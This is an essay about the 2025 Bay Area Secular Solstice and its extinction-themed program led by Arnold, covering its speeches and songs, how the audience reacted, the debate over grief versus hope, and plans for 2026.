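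The theater's chandeliers dimmed slightly with each more somber piece. Arnold talked about "Do You Hear What I Hear?", a carol written during the Cuban missile crisis, when many people had good reason to think they might die soon. Another speaker described having a dead friend cryogenically preserved, in the hope that future medicine could revive them. In a comment under *Little Echo* (2025), an essay about the evening, Arnold called cryonics a recurring "B Plot". He had not planned it that way, and was a bit sad that last-minute changes had made this the most cryonics-heavy Solstice he had led. Cryonics fits awkwardly with the main theme because it offers hope only if civilization survives and people remain to look after the frozen body.

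Arnold gave the "Last Solstice" speech sitting in the dark on the edge of the stage, his voice breaking. "Guys…" he whispered, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He said that this could be the last Solstice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was there, describes the theme of the night in almost the same words in *Little Echo* (thezvi, 2025), which supports Royster's report of the message. Mowshowitz adds that the outcome was "a live question" and could easily go either way, and that nobody was resigned to losing.

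Unlike "The Meditation on Winter", this speech was about Arnold, his listeners, and a danger that might kill them all before the following December.

The audience then sang "The Last Lifeboat". The host of a twelve-person Solstice in Copenhagen that winter left this song out to keep the mood lighter and more hopeful, according to *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* (2025). The Copenhagen group did sing "The X Days of X-Risk", which the host still found fun. The host switched off the main light at the line about unfriendly AI.

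The pieces after "The Last Lifeboat", including "Not Resigned" and the usual "Brighter Than Today", became more and more defiant, though Royster hesitated to call them hopeful. The house lights came up slowly, and people switched their fairy lights back on. The middle of the event reminded Mowshowitz of an old American soccer slogan, "I believe that we will win", though he notes that the team did not win.

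About two hours in, Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher with a popular YouTube channel, read his adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age". Lewis began by urging readers not to think their situation was new, and an article in the online magazine Seen & Unseen has applied the same advice to artificial general intelligence. People had always lived with plagues and raids, Lewis argued, and everyone was going to die anyway. If the bomb came, people should be doing sensible, human things such as praying, working and teaching, not huddling together thinking about bombs.

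Miles replaced the bomb with AI. In the passage that Royster quotes, the AI should find people working, teaching, singing, playing with children and "calling our elected representative". By including that call, Miles made trying to prevent the disaster one of the ordinary things a sensible person does, whereas Lewis wanted his readers to stop dwelling on the bomb.

Lewis's argument from ordinary mortality is also weaker when applied to extinction. His readers were all going to die, but most could expect their children to outlive them. Lewis had an answer to extinction because, as a Christian, he believed there was more than the natural world. A secular ceremony can borrow his advice about how to spend the time, but it can't use that answer.

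Several members of the community then gave short talks on "Living in a Possibly Doomed World". Yudkowsky stood up from his seat and told the audience that "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." "Skill issue" is gamers' slang, usually an insult to someone who blames the game for their loss. By December 8, Yudkowsky had published a longer written version, *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, in which he explains that he meant the phrase as encouragement, because a person may be able to learn a skill.

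He gives three methods of his own and doubts that they will work for many other people. First, as a writer, he finds the character who goes mad at the end of the world a cliché and declines to play him. Second, he reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him. Third, he simply decides to stay sane, which he explains by how he sometimes gets out of bed. He pictures himself getting up and lets the picture set off the movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he is not lying to himself about what is likely. In the same way, he avoids picturing himself falling apart.

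This addresses a small part of Arnold's problem with the Litany of Tarski, which was that a belief could change the thing it was about. A statement about what you are about to do can be a decision rather than a forecast, but one person cannot decide whether humanity survives that way.

Arnold had asked Yudkowsky for the talk because he had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about extinction. He liked that the spoken version treated sanity as a skill without dwelling on exactly how to practice it. One commenter on the written version thought it left out the harder part. In the commenter's view, people whose lives get their meaning from leaving a mark on a world that outlasts them could avoid melodrama and still not know what to do once they expect the world to end.

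The evening closed with "Five Thousand Years", a song in which people leave Earth and wave goodbye to a dying sun. Arnold wanted to end as hopefully as he could, but he had just said that he expected humanity to die out, so he needed a way to sing those words honestly.

A discussion under *Little Echo* offers one, drawing on an essay by Anna Salamon that distinguishes believing that a project will succeed, which means giving success a high probability, from believing in the project, which means choosing to put effort into it. A commenter gave the example of friends starting a band, who think it worth the trouble if it has at least a 50% chance of success. Each privately puts the chance at 70% if everyone stays and near zero if anyone leaves. If they all announce that they are certain to succeed, each has more to lose by backing out, and the band is more likely to stay together. The commenter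 added that members may then hide real doubts and other people may take the certainty literally. An audience that had just heard Arnold's speech was unlikely to take the certainty of "Five Thousand Years" literally.

### Rehearsals, exits and refunds

Arnold thought he was taking a considerable psychological risk with the audience. For each of his three rehearsals, he tried to invite people he expected to dislike the theme, and he then rewrote whatever had put them off. Half an hour before the doors opened, he was still reworking a speech with someone who had felt alienated at the dress rehearsal. That person later told him the final versions met a wide range of people where they were.

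The rehearsals tested the wording seriously, but they were less useful for judging how the dark part would feel, because anyone who had sat through a whole rehearsal knew that the mood would lift. Most people in the theater could only guess that from the holiday's usual structure.

During the dark part, Arnold told people they could step outside or stop paying attention if they needed to. He also planned a quiet conversation around a firepit at the afterparty, but the firepits were full when he arrived, the area was too loud for announcements, and some people who went looking for the conversation never found it. After the event, he offered to talk with anyone who had come away feeling worse and promised them a refund.

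Arnold heard that some people had left halfway through because the evening seemed too despairing, so they missed the later parts meant to help them. He had given people permission to leave, but he said his biggest mistake was probably not stressing, at the start of the dark part, that it might be intense and that he had worked hard to make sure the evening left people better off.

### What Arnold left out

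Arnold most regretted a gap in the short talks near the end. He had wanted them to show a wide range of ways to live with a high risk of extinction, including choosing not to work on the problem. He considered that choice legitimate but could not find anyone to speak for it. A few people thought about speaking but decided against it because the mood of the event felt wrong to them.

He listed some talks that almost happened. In one, the speaker would have told people that there might be nothing for them to do about extinction, and that they did not need a task. Another was from someone who had failed at various large personal goals, eventually stopped having them, and become happier. In a third, the speaker would have pointed out that only humanity might be doomed and the world would live on.

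Losing these talks left the program with a higher proportion of speakers who were trying to prevent the disaster. Miles's reading partly made up for it, since most of the activities he named had nothing to do with AI. But in 2023 the therapist from MIRI had explicitly told people they could work on something else, and in 2025 Arnold found nobody to say that they lived that way. He had tested his own speeches on people who disliked the theme, but he could not make such people want to go on stage, and making the evening darker made it harder to recruit the speakers who would have balanced it.

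He also cut a subplot about the future having arrived. When he started the holiday in 2011, much of the future the songs described was still far off, but by 2025 some of it was happening. He had meant to bring back his 2012 song "Gonna be a Cyborg", partly because its details had become dated.

The same subplot was to include a song and a speech by Claude. Arnold planned to give Claude the whole script just before the event, ask which themes were missing, and have it write about them. In a trial three months earlier, Claude answered that the script had plenty of dread in its second act and resolve in its third, but nothing between them about the daily work of trying to solve a problem without knowing whether you will succeed. Arnold agreed. The speech, which he enjoyed more than the song, is about an invented friend named Sarah, who studies what goes on inside AI models. When someone asks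 how the work is going, she says that the model lights up in interesting ways and nobody knows what that means yet, "So… Tuesday, I guess?", then laughs and goes back to work.

Arnold dropped the segment because the evening was already very long and the idea would have needed more time in the third act. He had wanted it to prompt people to start treating AIs' participation in human life as real, alongside the danger. The cut also removed a speech about an AI safety worker having an ordinary week.

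## Hope or grief: the argument from December 2025 to December 2026

Arnold started defending the evening within days. In *Follow Through on Bay Solstice*, he gave two reasons why the community had needed a ceremony about extinction at least once.

The first reason was that he thought many people had not worked through their grief. The second was honesty. *Future Proofing Solstice* explains this with a LessWrong slogan, "Yes Requires the Possibility of No", meaning that a ceremony's hopeful answer tells people little if a bad answer was never possible.

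Other organizers share the principle. In *What is Solstice?*, Speyer (2024) told an audience that the holiday began as an attempt to match religious winter gatherings "without compromising on truth". He added that the world is full of frightening things, and that people should face them "squarely, and together".

But honesty alone doesn't require an evening of grief, since Arnold would also have accepted a host who openly declined to raise the question. The case for doing more depends on people already carrying that grief, and the evidence for this is mostly Arnold's sense of a community he knows well. One attendee commented that the middle hour had brought up grief and anger they thought they had already processed. This fits Arnold's belief that the grief was there, but the attendee went home feeling worse.

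The two reasons also have different implications for how often to hold such a ceremony. One is enough to show that a Solstice can voice a bad answer, but grief can be a reason to hold more, because new people arrive every year and the news about AI keeps changing. Arnold nevertheless opposed repeating it every year, telling Royster by email that he didn't think it would be healthy. He said little about why one such evening would help and several would harm. A criticism he reported himself suggests a possible reason.

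### The critic who stayed away

Someone who had decided not to attend told Arnold that rationalist culture seemed fixated on pessimism, and that it was unhealthy for the community's biggest holiday to embrace it. The critic thought people were gaining status by being vulnerably sad in front of everyone, and competing somewhat to make the audience cry.

Arnold called this a real concern, worth at least keeping track of, and agreed that the culture has a pessimistic bent. But he argued that the community's average level of pessimism is "approximately correct" as a prediction and lets people react early to bad things. In the COVID pandemic, for example, rationalists took the virus seriously and locked down early, which he still considers right. A year later, though, many of them seemed stuck in group arrangements that were probably too cautious, and had lost some of their ability to act. He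 concluded that a group can be right about a danger and still have something wrong with its culture.

The example supports the critic at least as much as it supports Arnold. People made a good forecast and then handled it badly for a year, and a yearly ceremony of grief could encourage the same thing. The example is also weak evidence about AI, because people could check their predictions about COVID within weeks and correct them.

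Arnold's defense doesn't address the complaint about status, since people can compete to be moving about a danger that is real. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Of the two best-loved pieces in the 2019 program, Habryka's "Eulogy" fits the critic's description and the cheerful "Singularity" doesn't. The people who complained that Tchetchetkine's 2023 program wasn't dark enough fit it better, because they were judging a ceremony partly by how dark it was. An organizer who wanted to please them would have to make each program darker than the last, which would be a good reason not to repeat what Arnold did.

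The other danger, that a ritual might change what people believe, has worried Arnold for most of the holiday's history. LessWrong's *Secular Solstice* page lists his posts "The Value (and Danger) of Ritual", from December 30, 2011, and "On Rationalist Solstice and Epistemic Caution", from 2018.

Hopeful ceremonies carry this danger too. An audience that links arms and sings about the next five thousand years also absorbs a view of humanity's odds, and is less likely to object because that view is pleasant. The objection therefore applies to any Solstice that takes a position on whether humanity will survive. It is stronger against a dark one if false alarm hurts people more than false reassurance, but on this subject false reassurance could be harmful too. Asking people for their p(doom) before and after the ceremony would show whether it changed, but no such comparison seems to exist.

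### "I believe that we will win"

Mowshowitz shares Arnold's forecast and writes in *Little Echo* that "By default, we lose." But in the middle of the event, and again while writing, he kept hearing the old soccer slogan "I believe that we will win."

As forecasts, these two sentences contradict each other, but they are consistent if the second expresses a resolve to act. Mowshowitz says he acts in accordance with the bad odds, and the rest of the essay is about what he does. He was crying as he wrote it. He planned to spend that day with friends, watching football and then going to a wedding described as "not a wedding." On almost all other days, he says, he will mostly turn down such pleasures to sit at his computer, follow the flood of AI news and try again to explain it. He asks people not to tell him to stop, because someone has to do it. His advice, drawn from sports, is never to leave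 a ballgame early and to play to win.

People arguing over the Solstice conflate a forecast (how likely humanity is to survive), an emotion (how they feel about that) and a resolve (what they will do). Mowshowitz's forecast is grim, he feels a good deal of grief and joy, and his resolve is firm. Other people combine the three differently.

Brennan, who led the 2024 Bay Solstice, wrote an article for *Asterisk* magazine about people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, the post announcing it, quotes Matthew Gray, a board member of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. Gray has multiple sclerosis and says he isn't very worried about it because he is "pretty sure the robots will kill me first". Before that, he didn't worry much about aging because he expected the disease to kill him first. His forecast is at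 least as grim as Arnold's, but he shows far less distress. Brennan adds that, from this point of view, people who expect AI to kill them face the oldest problem there is. This comparison has the same weakness as Lewis's argument about the atomic bomb, since a person who dies of multiple sclerosis leaves other people behind and extinction would not.

The attendee whose grief resurfaced describes a third combination. They watched the 2022 ceremony online and attended the 2024 one in person, and found both moving and useful as calls to action. They left the 2024 ceremony feeling defiant and eager to do their part. In 2025, they found the uplifting final section more intellectual than emotional, and weakly argued compared with what came before. They left "angry and sad" and called the experience "Depression as a service". They don't say that their forecast had changed. The 2025 program gave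 them more emotion and less resolve, although its later songs were meant to be defiant.

Some of the disagreement looks smaller once the forecast is separated from the emotion. Arnold's argument from honesty is about the forecast, and it requires only that a host may say the odds are bad. The critic's main complaint was about emotion and about people gaining status by displaying it, so replying that the pessimism is accurate leaves much of the complaint unanswered. A host could state a bleak forecast in two sentences and spend the rest of the evening on something other than sadness.

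The three are not fully independent, though. Resolve can accomplish something only if survival is neither certain nor impossible, as in Mowshowitz's forecast. Grief may also be hard to skip. Arnold thought that a fear people have not faced has more power over them, which would make it harder for them to act well. But for the attendee, facing the fear seems to have given it more power, at least for several days.

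People also disagree about which of the three the holiday is for. A commenter on Heninger's 2024 essay, *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, told him that preaching humility and acceptance instead of striving and heroism would go against one of the core purposes of Solstice. On that view, a ceremony that leaves people sad and no more inclined to act has failed, even if everything in it is true. Heninger replied that his hopes for changing the ceremony were much more modest.

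The Copenhagen group found a way to practice resolve without agreeing on humanity's odds of survival. According to *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025*, the twelve guests read Dylan Thomas's poem "Do Not Go Gentle into That Good Night", saying some of the words together. One person had to begin each stanza alone, and the host didn't choose who. People looked around in silence for five to ten seconds before someone began the first stanza, but they started the later ones quickly, which moved the host a little. The exercise would be hard to do with 490 people.

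### Whom the ceremony is for

Amanda Luce, who blogged about attending the Bay ceremony, at first had reservations about a Solstice focused on AI because she thought it would exclude newcomers, or "normies". She changed her mind while walking through Berkeley to the afterparty. "That service was for us," she wrote, in a passage that Royster quotes. "It was for the AI Doomers." She also wrote that it is sometimes important to do the rituals "that we need for ourselves".

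This is a reasonable defense of holding such a ritual somewhere, but it doesn't settle whether the ritual should be the big public one. Tchetchetkine, who is less pessimistic than Arnold, told Royster that Solstice was the community's biggest event and compared the time around it to a pilgrimage season, with friends traveling from Paris and Berlin. She values its frank treatment of death and finds it "heavy and cathartic and joyful". If everyone comes to this one gathering, giving it to one group is worse for the others than it would be at an ordinary event.

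Arnold proposed that different groups take turns being the focus of the Solstice. He argued that an organizer can either try to accommodate everyone fully every year or focus on one group while still making the evening worthwhile for the rest. He preferred the second because it allows for higher peaks and lets organizers put more of themselves into the program. The favored group, he said, should be at least a substantial minority of those attending. In return, he asked attendees to learn to appreciate a wider range of ceremonies. Anyone who wanted a Solstice for exactly their own people could hold a small one, a "smolstice", on the night of December 21.

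He acknowledged that an organizer who does this risks the public's trust in the holiday, and may lose the trust of particular people even if the evening succeeds overall. Taking turns also works best for regulars. Someone who flies in from Paris once, or whose first Solstice is about human extinction, doesn't experience the balance over several years.

The smolstice suggestion could also be used against his own argument. If people with unusual needs should hold a small ceremony at home, the most pessimistic attendees, by his own guess fewer than a quarter of the audience, could have done that in 2025 and left the theater to everyone else. His case for using the large event therefore depends heavily on the less pessimistic people he had in mind, who didn't know how to think about the question.

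No survey of the Solstice audience exists to check his guess against, but a neighboring group has been surveyed. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, so about a quarter gave 50% or more. Nine gave at least 70%.

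Arnold's own p(doom), above 50%, would put him in the most pessimistic quarter of this group, though he would not be an outlier. The comparison is rough because the question covered every cause, not just AI, and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The attendees had also chosen to work on these risks, and one critic of the survey objected that the organizers had selected them partly for sharing a set of views. The survey measures how pessimistic such people are, not whether Arnold is right that the pessimism is approximately correct.

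### How people took it

The first feedback Arnold received was heartfelt praise from people at MIRI and Anthropic, people who don't think much about AI, and people who do but are much more optimistic than he is. He said he wouldn't expect to have heard the negative feedback yet, and asked people who had left halfway or chosen not to come to fill in a form.

He had some of the results when he wrote to Royster, less than two weeks after the event. He said a small minority had felt "alienated" or "annoyed", while plenty of others had found the evening moving or even "healing". He does not seem to have published any counts, so we can't tell how small the minority was or how many of the people who walked out replied. Those who left in distress may well not have wanted to fill in a form about it.

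Individual reactions varied. A viewer who had wanted to attend for several years wrote "that was beautiful" under *Livestream for Bay Secular Solstice*. The attendee who left angry and sad was glad Arnold had tried the experiment and admired its artistic strength, but thought they probably shouldn't come to another one as dark unless they were in a much better state beforehand. Most of the people this attendee heard from at the afterparty had not been to the ceremony, and a few had come to mock it.

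At the same afterparty, someone told this attendee that they had left the Solstice after ten minutes because the tone wasn't for them. The audience had probably got no further than the opening songs by then, so this early departure had little to do with the darkest part. The people who left halfway through because of the despair are more direct evidence against Arnold's plan.

### Plans for 2026

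As of December 5, 2026, there appears to be no public date, creative lead or theme for a Bay Solstice this winter, and no public discussion of what should follow Arnold's program. One may still be planned, since three of the last four took place in the second half of December. The only publicly listed Bay solstice event of 2026, *Bay Summer Solstice 2026*, was a different kind of festival. It invited people to a shoreline park in Richmond on June 20 to celebrate "warmth, light, and community" and to march to the sea at sunset, singing and drumming.

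Screwtape (2026) opened the thread *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026* on November 19 for organizers to list their winter events, and within the hour had added New York, on December 19, and Boston, on January 2. The introduction describes a night of reflection on the dangers facing civilization. It mentions disease, hunger, cold and worse dangers from science or an indifferent universe, but doesn't name AI. It also says, "Together, we can build a better future."

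The clearest plan for a darker ceremony comes from Copenhagen. In 2025 the host kept the central candle lit throughout to keep the evening hopeful. Right afterward, the host told the guests that the next one would be darker and more about the end of the world, and later wrote of wanting to keep the sense of agency and responsibility. Arnold's warning against repeating his program was about the large public event, whereas a host with a dozen guests, most of them regulars, can see how each is taking it.
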